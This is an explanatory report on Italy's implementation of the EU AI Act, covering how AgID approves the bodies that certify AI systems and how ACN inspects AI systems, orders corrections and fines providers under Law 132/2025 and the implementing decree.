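# Italy's AI authorities under Law 132/2025: the cybersecurity agency ACN and the digital agency AgID

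## The EU AI Act, Law 132/2025 and the two agencies

Italy divides the job of applying the EU AI Act between two government agencies. The Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale (AgID), which works to digitalise the public administration, is the notifying authority. It assesses, approves and monitors the organisations that may certify AI systems, and notifies the European Commission of them. The Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale (ACN), the national cybersecurity agency, is the market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market or in use. ACN is also Italy's single point of contact on the AI Act for the Commission, other member states and the public.

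Law 132/2025, Italy's national AI law of 23 September 2025, gives both agencies these roles but contains little detail on how they should carry them out. It leaves inspection powers, fines and procedures to a legislative decree, which the government writes on Parliament's authority and within limits that Parliament sets. The Cabinet gave the decree final approval on 4 August 2026.

### What the AI Act requires

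The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It grades AI systems by risk. The government's explanatory report on the decree, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), lists the usual four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as the social scoring of citizens. A high-risk system may go on sale only if it meets requirements in areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system counts as high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because it has a listed sensitive use, such as screening job applicants (Annex III). Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, such as making it possible for a chatbot's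 users to know that they are talking to a machine. The Act places almost no duties on most other systems.

The duties of a person or company under the AI Act depend on their role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. For example, a firm that sells CV-screening software is a provider, and an employer that uses the software to screen applications is a deployer. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output within the EU.

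A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it. For some systems the provider may do the check itself, while others must be checked by an outside organisation called a notified body. Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to name at least one notifying authority to approve notified bodies, at least one market surveillance authority to monitor the systems themselves, and a single point of contact.

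Italy missed the 2 August 2025 deadline because the bill naming AgID and ACN was still before Parliament. The law took effect sixty-nine days later.

The Act's other duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules on general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath chatbots and many other products, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcing them. The transparency duties of Article 50 followed on 2 August 2026. Most high-risk duties were due the same day, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), came into force six days earlier and postponed them. *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), by the technology company noze, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed sensitive use and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

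The delay leaves ACN with fewer rules to enforce until the end of 2027. AgID gains less time, because a provider that needs an outside certificate by a given date needs an approved certifier well before then.

### The two agencies

Decree-Law 83/2012 created AgID in June 2012 from earlier public bodies for computing and innovation. The agency drafts the three-year plan for information technology in the public administration and writes technical guidelines that public offices follow. It also accredits the companies that issue SPID, the digital identity Italians use to log in to public services, and supervises those that issue qualified electronic signatures. This is the earlier work most similar to its new role, since in both AgID vouches for private organisations whose checks other people rely on. The Prime Minister, or a delegated minister, sets the agency's policy direction, supervises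 it, and appoints its director general after a public selection.

The government set up ACN, the younger of the two agencies, by Decree-Law 82/2021 of 14 June 2021, which Parliament converted into Law 109/2021 that August. ACN took over AgID's cybersecurity functions. It hosts the national team to which companies and public bodies report cyberattacks. It also enforces NIS2, the EU's rules on the security of essential networks, so it came to the AI Act with some experience of inspecting companies. The Prime Minister appoints and dismisses its director general after a Cabinet deliberation, and must first inform the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The director general reports directly to the Prime Minister, or to the member of government who holds the delegated powers over national security.

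Both agencies therefore ultimately answer to the same office. Neither has the standing of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's independent data protection authority, and whether their status satisfies the AI Act is disputed.

Article 6 of Law 132/2025 exempts the cybersecurity activities that ACN carries out to protect national security, though they must still respect constitutional rights. ACN may therefore run some of its own AI systems under rules separate from those that apply to the systems it supervises.

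### From the bill to the law

The Cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, about seven weeks before the EU formally adopted the AI Act. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio proposed it, and the Cabinet asked both chambers to schedule it quickly (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2024). The bill reached the Senate on 20 May 2024, according to a dossier by the lower house, the Camera dei deputati.

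On 4 November 2024 the European Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion on the bill, under a procedure that lets it object to national technical rules before they become law. Burelli (2025), a scholar of EU law at the University of Milan, identifies Article 5(1)(d) as one of the provisions at issue. As enacted, it lets public procurement platforms favour AI suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres, subject to competition law and the principles of non-discrimination and proportionality.

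The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies amended it on 25 June and returned it the next day, according to the parallel text in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The Senate gave its final vote on 17 September. The law was promulgated on 23 September, published on 25 September and entered into force on 10 October 2025. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb confirms this last date in *La nuova legge italiana sull’IA* (2025) and describes Italy as the first member state with a comprehensive framework law on AI.

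### Article 20: who does what

Article 20 of Law 132/2025 covers the authorities in five paragraphs (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

Paragraph 1 makes AgID and ACN the "national authorities for artificial intelligence" and divides the work between them. AgID promotes the innovation and development of AI, and defines and carries out the procedures for assessing, accrediting, notifying and monitoring the bodies that verify AI systems. ACN supervises AI systems, which expressly includes inspections and sanctions, and promotes AI in relation to cybersecurity. Each agency therefore has a mandate both to encourage AI and to control it. Together they must set up and run regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. They must consult the Defence Ministry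 on systems with both civil and military uses, and the Justice Ministry on systems for the courts.

Paragraph 2 designates AgID as the notifying authority under Article 70 of the AI Act, and ACN as the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. Both paragraphs also allow for the central bank (Banca d'Italia), the stock market regulator (CONSOB) and the insurance supervisor (IVASS), which act as market surveillance authorities for certain financial uses of AI.

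Paragraph 3 requires the two agencies to work with each other, with other public administrations and with the independent authorities. It also creates a Coordination Committee at the Prime Minister's office. The permanent members are the two agencies' directors general and the head of the Prime Minister's Department for Digital Transformation. The Garante has no seat, but senior representatives of the three financial supervisors join when the committee discusses matters that concern them.

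Paragraph 4 preserves the existing powers of the Garante and of AGCOM, the communications regulator, which coordinates enforcement of the EU's rules for online platforms in Italy. Paragraph 5 amends ACN's founding decree to give AgID a representative in the Nucleo per la cybersicurezza, the group within ACN that helps the Prime Minister prevent and prepare for cyber crises.

### Article 24: the powers still to come

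Article 20 mentions inspections and sanctions but does not specify what an inspector may demand, how large the fines are, or how they are imposed. Article 24 delegates these matters to the government, which had twelve months from the law's entry into force to adopt one or more legislative decrees. It first had to obtain the opinions of the competent parliamentary committees, the Garante, and the Unified Conference, which brings together the state, regions and local authorities.

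The delegation requires the government to give the two agencies all the supervisory, inspection and sanctioning powers that the AI Act provides for, within the roles assigned to them by Article 20 of Law 132/2025. These include the power to impose the fines in Article 99 of the Act. The market surveillance authority must be able to require information from providers, inspect remotely or on site without notice, and check tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions. The decree may also depart from Law 689/1981, Italy's general statute on administrative penalties, and may let the agencies write detailed rules. If the government keeps to the spirit of Article 3(5) of Law 132/2025, it may not use the delegation to impose separate Italian requirements for AI systems on companies. Under that provision, the law creates no new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those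 of the AI Act.

Article 24 also covers many other subjects, from school curricula to police use of AI. The government split the material into two decrees. One deals with policing and with civil and criminal liability. The other, on which AgID and ACN depend, covers the authorities' powers and sets rules on training, the professions, work and health care.

### The decree's passage

The Cabinet approved this second decree in preliminary form on 10 June 2026. On 3 July the Minister for Relations with Parliament, Luca Ciriani, sent it to the Senate, where it became Atto del Governo 421. It has fifty-one articles, of which Articles 2 to 34 concern the national authorities. In his covering letter, which the Senate reproduces, Ciriani asked the committees to start at once, although four opinions, including those of ACN and AgID, were still missing. He said the provisions needed to come into force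 quickly.

Opinions followed within weeks. The data protection authority's opinion is dated 14 July (Garante Privacy, 2026), and its newsletter of 29 July publicised it. The Unified Conference adopted its opinion at an extraordinary session on 20 July (Conferenza Unificata, *Parere, ai sensi dell’articolo 24, comma 1, della legge 23 settembre 2025*, 2026). The competition authority, whose opinion Article 24 does not require, also made a submission to the two Chamber committees examining the text (Valentino, *Memoria del Presidente dell’Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato*, 2026). According to noze, the parliamentary committees gave their opinions before the Cabinet's last vote.

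That vote took place on 4 August 2026. The Cabinet's press release, reprinted by the builders' association ANCE as *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026), lists the changes since June. A new article involves the regions and autonomous provinces. The text specifies the Garante's powers over AI systems in law enforcement, migration and asylum, and border control. It also takes account of the Digital Omnibus and clarifies that searching for and selecting job candidates falls outside a ban on fully automated employment decisions. None of these changes affects the division of labour between AgID and ACN, which noze describes as unchanged.

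After the cabinet approves a legislative decree, the President of the Republic must issue it and the Gazzetta Ufficiale, the official journal, must publish it before it becomes law. The decree had not appeared in the Gazzetta as of 5 August, and its later publication, with a decree number and a date of entry into force, is unconfirmed. The full text of 3 July predates the August changes, so its wording and article numbers are those of a draft.

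The twelve-month delegation expired on 10 October 2026. Under Law 400/1988, the President must issue a legislative decree before the delegation expires, and the government must send over the text at least twenty days earlier, in this case by 20 September. The Cabinet had finished with more than six weeks to spare. Law 234/2012 automatically extends a delegation by three months, but only if the committees' forty days for giving an opinion end in the delegation's last thirty days or afterwards. Counted from 3 July, the forty days ended on 12 August, too early for the extension. A decree that the President had not signed by 10 October would therefore need new authority from Parliament.

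### What the agencies can lawfully do

The agencies can do some of their work without a decree. AgID has been the notifying authority since 10 October 2025, and Article 20 empowers it to define its procedures and to assess and notify certifying bodies. The AI Act directly sets the standards those bodies must meet. ACN can represent Italy before the Commission and the other member states. It can also receive complaints about AI systems, since the Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority.

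Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines but lets each member state set its own penalty rules, which Law 132/2025 leaves to the decree. Until the decree is in force, ACN cannot lawfully fine a company for breaching the AI Act, and it lacks the national provisions on unannounced inspections that Article 24 calls for. Once the decree takes effect, ACN could enforce the duties that already apply to AI systems, chiefly the bans and the transparency rules. It could not penalise breaches of the postponed high-risk duties until the new European dates because, as noze explains, the government aligned the penalty rules with the Digital Omnibus to avoid punishing conduct that EU law does not yet forbid.

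## AgID as notifying authority: approving the bodies that certify AI systems

The President issued the decree on 7 October 2026, three days before the deadline, as Legislative Decree 179/2026. It came into force on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* and Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026). Article 13 covers the notification system, as it did in the draft. The final text has 54 articles, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), while the draft had 51, so some of the draft's other provisions may have moved or changed.

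### What notification means

Notification is how a member state formally tells the Commission and the other member states that an organisation may assess high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. The notifying authority must first check that the organisation is independent and competent. Once the notification takes effect, the organisation becomes a notified body, and its certificates are valid throughout the EU.

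Notified bodies, not AgID, certify AI systems. The AI Act bars a notifying authority from offering the same services as the bodies it approves and from selling consultancy.

Accreditation is a finding by a national accreditation body that a laboratory or certifier is technically competent. EU law allows each country only one such body, and Italy's is Accredia. A laboratory accredited by Accredia still needs AgID's designation before it can certify anything under the AI Act. The Italian terminology is confusing because Article 20 of Law 132/2025 lists accreditation among AgID's tasks, and AgID's web page *Artificial Intelligence* repeats the word. In the law, the word most likely means approval in a general sense.

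ACN inspects products on the market, normally after a provider has put them on sale, but it and AgID need each other's information. If ACN finds a dangerous system that has a valid certificate, it deals with the provider, while AgID has to find out whether the certifier did its job. According to the explanatory report published by Senato della Repubblica, Article 7 of the draft required AgID and the market surveillance authorities to sign agreements to share data promptly and completely and to set up a rapid response to serious incidents. The article also made AgID responsible for coordinating with notifying authorities in other member states, so that certifiers meet similar standards everywhere.

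### Which systems need an outside certificate

Article 43 of the AI Act lets most providers of systems with a listed sensitive use check their own products. Under this "internal control" procedure, a provider of CV-screening software, for example, verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and post-sale monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. No notified body takes part, so AgID has no role.

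Software that picks out individual faces in a stadium crowd falls under different rules. Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which the Act may require a notified body. The provider must use one unless it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards recognised by the Commission) or equivalent Commission specifications, in which case it can still choose internal control. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can also ask for access to the training data and run its own tests. Its certificate lasts up to four years and is renewable. These requirements don't apply to software that only confirms that an employee's face matches the photo on a badge, because the biometric entry in Annex III excludes identity verification.

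The number of biometric providers that need a certificate therefore depends heavily on the standards. Every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body until suitable standards or specifications exist, after which many could switch to checking their own systems. When it proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the European Commission (2025) named the lack of harmonised standards as one of the obstacles to applying the Act.

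Two further rules reduce the number of bodies likely to apply to AgID. If a biometric system that needs third-party assessment is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the Act requires a market surveillance authority to serve as the notified body. Under the division of roles in the draft decree, this would be the Garante. If AI is part of a medical device that already needs third-party assessment, that assessment also covers the AI requirements, so the provider does not need a separate procedure.

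AgID's core work will probably involve a small number of specialised certifiers. This could change, because the Commission can extend third-party assessment to other uses in Annex III, including recruitment.

### One applicant, from application to withdrawal

Suppose a testing company in Milan wants to certify facial recognition systems. It applies to AgID, because the AI Act requires applicants to apply to the authority of the country where they are based. The application describes the assessments the company plans to carry out and the types of AI system it considers itself competent to assess. If Accredia has already accredited the company against the Act's requirements, the company attaches the certificate. If not, it must supply documents proving that it meets those requirements. A company that is already a notified body for other products can reuse its paperwork.

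AgID then examines the company's independence. The company may not take part in designing, developing, selling or using high-risk AI systems, or advise the firms whose products it assesses. It must be independent of the provider under assessment, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. These conditions could exclude some of the consultancies that know the technology best, if they also help clients build it.

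To pass the test of competence, the company needs permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. It also needs secure systems, procedures that protect clients' trade secrets, and liability insurance. It may subcontract work if the client agrees, but it remains fully responsible for the result and must have enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work.

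The AI Act lets a member state assign both this assessment and the later monitoring to its national accreditation body. Accredia would be an attractive choice for Italy because it already has assessors and AgID is short of staff. AgID would still make the designation. The Act also bars officials who assessed an applicant from deciding on its notification.

If AgID is satisfied, it designates the company and notifies the Commission and the other member states through NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies. The company cannot start work until they have had time to object, which is two weeks if the notification rests on an accreditation certificate and two months if it rests on other documents. Accreditation is optional, but it shortens this wait by about six weeks. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the authorisation is justified.

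AgID must keep monitoring the company after designating it. It can demand the company's files, including documents from clients, and the company must report significant changes that affect its designation. The Act sets no fixed interval for audits, so their frequency depends largely on national procedures and on how many staff AgID can assign to them.

If AgID learns that the company has been advising a client whose system it certified, AgID must investigate without delay, tell the company its objections and let it respond. AgID can then restrict the company's designation to certain activities, suspend it or withdraw it, depending on how serious the failure is. AgID informs the Commission and the other member states, and the company has ten days to tell its clients.

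The company's existing certificates do not automatically become void. AgID has to assess the effect on them and order the company to suspend or withdraw any that it should not have issued. If AgID fully withdraws the designation, the remaining certificates can stay valid for nine months, provided that the authority in the provider's country confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body takes responsibility for it in writing. Without these rules, a certifier's misconduct could force a client's product off the market even if nothing was wrong with it.

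### Who pays, and the lack of a confirmed notification

The provider pays the notified body for its assessment, and the AI Act requires these fees to take account of the size and needs of small firms. For AgID's own costs, Italy's general rule for CE marking, Article 47 of Law 52/1996, makes applicants pay for their designation procedure and designated bodies share the cost of later checks. If AgID follows that model, the Milan company would pay to apply and keep paying for supervision. A specialised certifier with few clients might not earn enough to justify the expense.

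It is unconfirmed whether Italy has notified any body under the AI Act. The Commission listed late designation of conformity assessment bodies among the obstacles it found across the EU, so delay is not only an Italian problem. An Italian provider does not strictly depend on AgID, because it can choose a notified body from any member state. If AgID is slow, the delay is more likely to hurt Italian certifiers, whose foreign competitors could sign up clients first, and small Italian firms that would prefer a certifier that works in Italian.

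### AgID's task of promoting AI

AgID promoted AI for years before Article 20 gave it a role in certification. In 2018 it published a white paper on AI in public services, after consulting about a hundred public and private organisations. It later prepared the national AI strategy for 2024–2026 with the Department for Digital Transformation. The strategy covers research, public administration, business and training. AgID lists targets of 150 AI innovation projects launched in 2025 and 400 in 2026. It also runs training sessions for officials, companies and researchers.

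AgID's most practical contribution for public offices is a set of guidelines on adopting AI, which focus on legal compliance and the effects on an office's organisation. AgID issued the draft under Resolution 17/2025 and consulted the public from 18 February to 20 March 2025. A page on its website, written after Law 132/2025 was passed that September, still described the guidelines as going through the adoption process. The procedure is slow partly because Article 71 of Italy's Digital Administration Code requires AgID to consult the administrations concerned and obtain the Unified Conference's opinion. The three-year plan for public information technology also calls for guidelines on buying and developing AI systems.

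These activities are in some tension with AgID's role in approving certification bodies. An agency with a target for launching AI projects has a reason to want certificates to be quick and easy to get, and so to be lenient with the bodies that issue them. The opposition Democratic Party's group in the lower house, Deputati PD, criticised the bill for lacking a single, independent AI authority. The group welcomed the adoption of its own amendment against obligations beyond those of EU law, and was not asking for stricter rules on companies.

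The government's explanatory report presents preventing AI's risks and making full use of its opportunities as complementary aims of the decree. The structure of the AI Act offers a better defence of having AgID both promote AI and supervise certifiers. AgID does not decide whether any particular AI system is safe, it must not have a conflict of interest with the certifiers it assesses, and other member states can object to a weak applicant. These safeguards work reasonably well for individual decisions, but they do little about how AgID divides its staff between the two jobs. If it has too few people for both, it could assign most of them to promotion and supervise certifiers only lightly, without making a biased decision. A single independent authority would have the same problem if it also promoted AI.

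### The Italian sandbox

AgID and ACN must jointly run a regulatory sandbox, which combines their roles of encouraging and controlling AI. The draft called it the *Spazio di Sperimentazione italiano per l'IA* and set out its rules in Articles 26 to 31. The national AI strategy sets the wider priorities. According to AgID, the Department for Digital Transformation drafts the strategy with support from both agencies and revises it every two years.

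The AI Act sets many of the rules for how a sandbox works. A company and the supervising authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time. The authority gives guidance, watches for risks, and can stop the tests if a serious risk cannot be reduced enough. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority must be involved. At the end, the company receives a report on what it did and learned. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must count this report in the company's favour when they assess the system. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others.

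Selection criteria must be transparent and fair, and each applicant must receive an answer within three months. Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, have priority if they are based or have a branch in the EU and meet the criteria. They normally take part free of charge, which helps those that cannot afford specialist lawyers but means that the agencies collect no fees from the firms they must prioritise.

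The Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. That leaves Italy about nine months from the decree's entry into force. If a sandbox opened on the day of the deadline, providers of biometric or recruitment systems would have only four months to test in it before their high-risk duties begin.

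### Staff and money

The government has given the agencies these tasks without new funding. The draft required them to use their existing staff, equipment and money. Yet the government acknowledges in its own papers that AgID has persistent staff shortages. Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources, including enough permanently available staff with a thorough understanding of AI, and to report regularly to the Commission on whether they have done so. AgID seems unlikely to meet that standard without extra money, unless it charges applicants or leaves much of the technical work to Accredia.

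ACN began with considerably more resources than AgID. Its 2021 founding decree provided for an initial staff of 300 and for funding that would rise from €41 million in 2022 to €110 million in 2026 and €122 million a year from 2027. AgID's 2012 founding decree capped its staff at 150. Later laws can change these figures, and the figures do not show how many people work at either agency today. ACN's budget also has to cover its whole cybersecurity mission, so it may have few people to assign to AI.

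The draft's only new source of income is fines, and the proceeds would go back to each agency. This money can help only later, because an agency needs investigators before it can impose a fine, and most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. AgID will probably receive little, as it will have few notified bodies to supervise. Keeping the fines would also give both agencies a financial interest in finding breaches, and a budget that depends on fines would shrink if companies obeyed the law.

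## ACN as market surveillance authority: inspections, orders and fines

As market surveillance authority, ACN checks AI systems that are already on sale or in use, except in fields such as finance and policing, which other authorities supervise. The government created ACN to work on cybersecurity, and under NIS2 it checks whether organisations such as hospitals and power companies protect their networks against attack. The AI Act also requires it to check how AI systems affect people in normal use. For example, hiring software can be very hard to hack and still rank women below equally qualified men. The two jobs overlap in Article 15 of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks. Other articles cover training data, human oversight and record-keeping, where a cybersecurity agency probably has less experience.

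Articles 14 to 25 of the July draft decree, published by the Italian Senate, set out most of ACN's procedure and the fines. Some amounts may differ in the final text.

### Four ways to open a case

Suppose that in spring 2028, when the high-risk duties already apply to recruitment software, a supermarket chain ranks job applicants with a program made by a company in Turin. The program lowers the scores of applicants with gaps in employment, so women who have taken maternity leave end up near the bottom of the list. Under Article 16 of the draft, ACN could open a case on its own initiative or after a serious-incident report, a complaint that is not manifestly unfounded, or a referral from another authority.

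The Turin company would file the incident report. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination at work. The company must report as soon as it establishes that its program caused the breach, or probably did, and no more than fifteen days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the supermarket notices the problem first, it must immediately inform the company and then ACN. ACN has seven days from receiving the company's report to take appropriate measures. But a biased ranking is easier to miss than an injury, and either firm may overlook the pattern unless it compares men's and women's scores.

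A rejected applicant can also complain to ACN, which must take her complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the Act gives her no right to a decision. She would have to seek compensation elsewhere, for example in court. The draft left the details of the complaints procedure to a decree by ACN's director general. Until the director general issues it, the applicant can write to ACN, but there is no set time for an answer.

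Another authority, such as a labour inspectorate that has received several complaints about the same employer, might refer the case to ACN. ACN could also pick a few widely used hiring programs and test them. Testing may be the most useful route for recruitment, because rejected applicants rarely see anyone else's score.

### Documents and inspections

ACN would probably start by requesting documents. The AI Act gives it full access to the provider's technical documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, remotely if necessary. It could then run the system on pairs of CVs that differ only in a year of leave. ACN can obtain the source code only after tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. It must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess compliance. It must also protect the company's trade secrets.

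Article 15 of the draft expressly mentioned unannounced inspections, remote or on site, only for tests in real-world conditions, in which a provider tries out a system outside the laboratory before selling it. For a program already on sale, ACN gets the power indirectly, through a reference to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. That regulation lets authorities inspect sites unannounced, enter business premises and acquire samples under a cover identity, so ACN could subscribe to the hiring program while posing as an ordinary employer. Under the draft, ACN also had to coordinate its inspections with the Guardia di finanza, Italy's financial police.

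However, the draft left the rules for using these powers, and for issuing any resulting orders, to a regulation that the Prime Minister adopts on ACN's proposal. The June version, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, already provided for this regulation, and the July version added that it must follow Article 17(3) of Law 400/1988, a procedure that includes an opinion from the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. Neither version set a deadline for the regulation, although both set a ninety-day deadline for a less important decree on the cost of checking products that turn out to break the rules.

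ACN could argue that the two EU regulations already give it its powers directly. But a company inspected before the Italian rules existed could reasonably reply that, under the decree, an Italian regulation defines how ACN may inspect, and no such regulation exists. This objection is weaker for document requests, because the AI Act itself describes that access in detail. ACN would be wise to wait for the regulation before entering anyone's premises.

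### From evaluation to recall

If ACN has sufficient reason to believe that a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 of the AI Act requires it to check whether the system meets all the requirements that apply to it. In the Turin case, the likely weak point is the training data, which providers must examine for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also take steps to correct those biases. ACN must cooperate with the authorities that protect fundamental rights, and must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before making a decision.

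If ACN finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the program within a deadline of at most fifteen working days. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the program out of use among existing customers. For software that runs online, a recall may simply mean switching it off. Three weeks might be enough to remove employment gaps from a scoring formula, but probably not to retrain and test a complex model, so the company might have to take the program off the market while it works on a new version.

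If employers in France and Spain also use the program, ACN must tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered, and the company must fix the problem throughout the EU. If the company doesn't, ACN provisionally bans or restricts the program in Italy and notifies the Commission and the other member states again. They then have three months to object. If nobody objects, ACN's measure counts as justified and the other countries must also restrict the program, even though one agency did most of the technical work. If someone objects, the Commission has six months from ACN's notification to decide, and ACN must withdraw the measure if the Commission finds it unjustified. For prohibited practices, the two periods are thirty and sixty days.

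Article 80 lets ACN overrule the Turin company if it classifies its program as not high-risk because a human recruiter makes the final choice. ACN can also fine the company if it misclassified the program to avoid the rules. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people, and a program that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them. Under Article 82, ACN can demand changes even to a system that meets every requirement if it still puts people at risk. Article 83 covers formal failings, such as a missing CE marking or declaration of conformity.

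### How large the fines can be

Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The higher figure applies, except for small and medium-sized firms, which face the lower one. The draft decree kept these caps for prohibited practices, providers and false information, but lowered them for everyone else.

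| Breach | AI Act ceiling | Draft decree ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35m or 7% | €35m or 7% |
| Duties of providers of high-risk systems | €15m or 3% | €15m or 3% |
| Duties of providers' authorised representatives | €15m or 3% | €12m or 2% |
| Duties of importers | €15m or 3% | €10m or 2% |
| Duties of distributors | €15m or 3% | €7m or 1% |
| Transparency duties | €15m or 3% | €5m or 1.5% |
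| Duties of notified bodies | €15m or 3% | €3m or 1.5% |
| Duties of deployers | €15m or 3% | €1m or 0.5% |
| False or misleading information | €7.5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1% |

The government's explanatory report, also in Senato della Repubblica, justifies the scale as a balance between innovation and the public interest. Deployers arguably deserve gentler treatment, since the supermarket did not design the program and may be unable to inspect it. But the supermarket decides how much its recruiters rely on the ranking, and it turns the applicants away. It is also unclear whether EU law allows the lower ceilings. Article 99 sets fines of "up to" €15 million, which could mean that member states may choose a lower maximum, or that authorities must be able to impose the full amount in a serious case. Companies that ACN fines have no reason to object to a low ceiling, so any challenge would probably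 have to come from the Commission.

If a company sells hiring software trained on biased data, the AI Act normally caps the fine at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. ACN could therefore fine a group with €800 million in turnover up to €24 million. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the cap is the lower of the two figures. A firm with fewer than 250 employees and €20 million in turnover would face a maximum fine of €600,000, instead of the €15 million, or three quarters of its annual sales, that the ordinary rule would allow.

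If the two companies had only used the software, the draft's ceilings for deployers would apply: €4 million for the group and €100,000 for the firm. The firm's ceiling depends on a change in the July version, which tied the Act's reversed rule for small firms to the decree's own ceilings. The June version said only that small firms' fines follow that rule, which refers to the EU ceilings, so it could be read as exposing a small deployer to a fine of €600,000.

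The ceiling may not depend on the whole group's turnover. Article 23 of the draft defined turnover as that of "the company or entity", as shown in its latest approved accounts. If the provider is a subsidiary with €100 million in sales, 3% is only €3 million, so the fixed ceiling of €15 million would apply instead. However, the Court of Justice of the EU held in February 2025, in a case about the Danish retailer ILVA, that the ceiling for a data protection fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, which can include the parent company. Article 99 of the AI Act also uses the term "undertaking", so ACN would have a good argument for counting the entire group's turnover.

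The draft halved the maximum fines for natural persons who are subject to the Act, such as a self-employed developer. If this reduction applies on top of the rule for small firms, a developer with €200,000 in turnover who sells biased hiring software would face a fine of at most €3,000. According to the explanatory report, a company's managers and shareholders do not pay fines for the company's breaches. Articles 19 to 24 of the draft contained no separate rule for public bodies, although the Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities may fine them.

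### Warnings, orders and the penalty procedure

Within these ceilings, the fine depends on criteria such as the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional, and how far the company cooperated. The draft added a further criterion, namely whether the company broke a substantive or a formal duty.

For minor breaches, ACN could impose a penalty other than a fine. It could order the company to end the breach and not repeat it or, if the breach had already ended, publish a statement naming the company and what it did. A company that missed the deadline in such an order would face a fine up to a third higher than the one for the original breach. If ACN would have fined the €20 million firm €300,000 for the original breach, the fine could rise to €400,000. The increase could not take the fine above the normal ceiling, so a fine of €540,000 could rise only to €600,000. The order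 to end a breach is a penalty, separate from the corrective order under Article 79, which aims to remove a risk.

ACN must put its allegations to the company before imposing any penalty, and must give reasons for its decision. The draft left the remaining steps and time limits to the sanctions regulation provided for in ACN's founding decree. It also excluded the option, normally available under Italy's general law on administrative penalties, of closing a case early by paying a reduced sum. ACN would publish an extract of each decision on its website and add a note if the company appealed. It would leave out the company's name if publication could endanger cybersecurity or a criminal investigation, or cause disproportionate harm.

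Under Article 20 of the draft, AgID could fine a notified body (a certifier) up to €3 million or 1.5% of turnover for lacking independence or doing its assessments badly. It could also punish false or misleading information with a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A large certifier with less than €500 million in turnover would therefore risk a bigger fine for misleading AgID than for poor assessments or a lack of independence. The draft did not make clear which agency would fine a provider that misleads its certifier. Article 20 let AgID penalise false information when acting as notifying authority, while Article 21 let the market surveillance authorities impose every penalty in the chapter within their own fields.

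### Contact point and critical-infrastructure register

Article 6 of the draft required ACN, as single point of contact, to publish its contact details on its website, and the Commission keeps a list of all the national contact points. In the same role, ACN must report to the Commission each year the fines that Italian authorities have imposed under the Act and any related litigation. AgID and the other market surveillance authorities must therefore promptly inform ACN of their own penalties and disputes. These reports should eventually show whether Italy's low ceilings for deployers lead to lower fines than elsewhere.

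The national register covers high-risk systems that serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, such as a program that keeps the pressure in a city's gas network within safe limits. Under the Act, providers register these systems there instead of in the largely public EU database used for most other systems with a listed sensitive use. A public list of this software would be useful to attackers.

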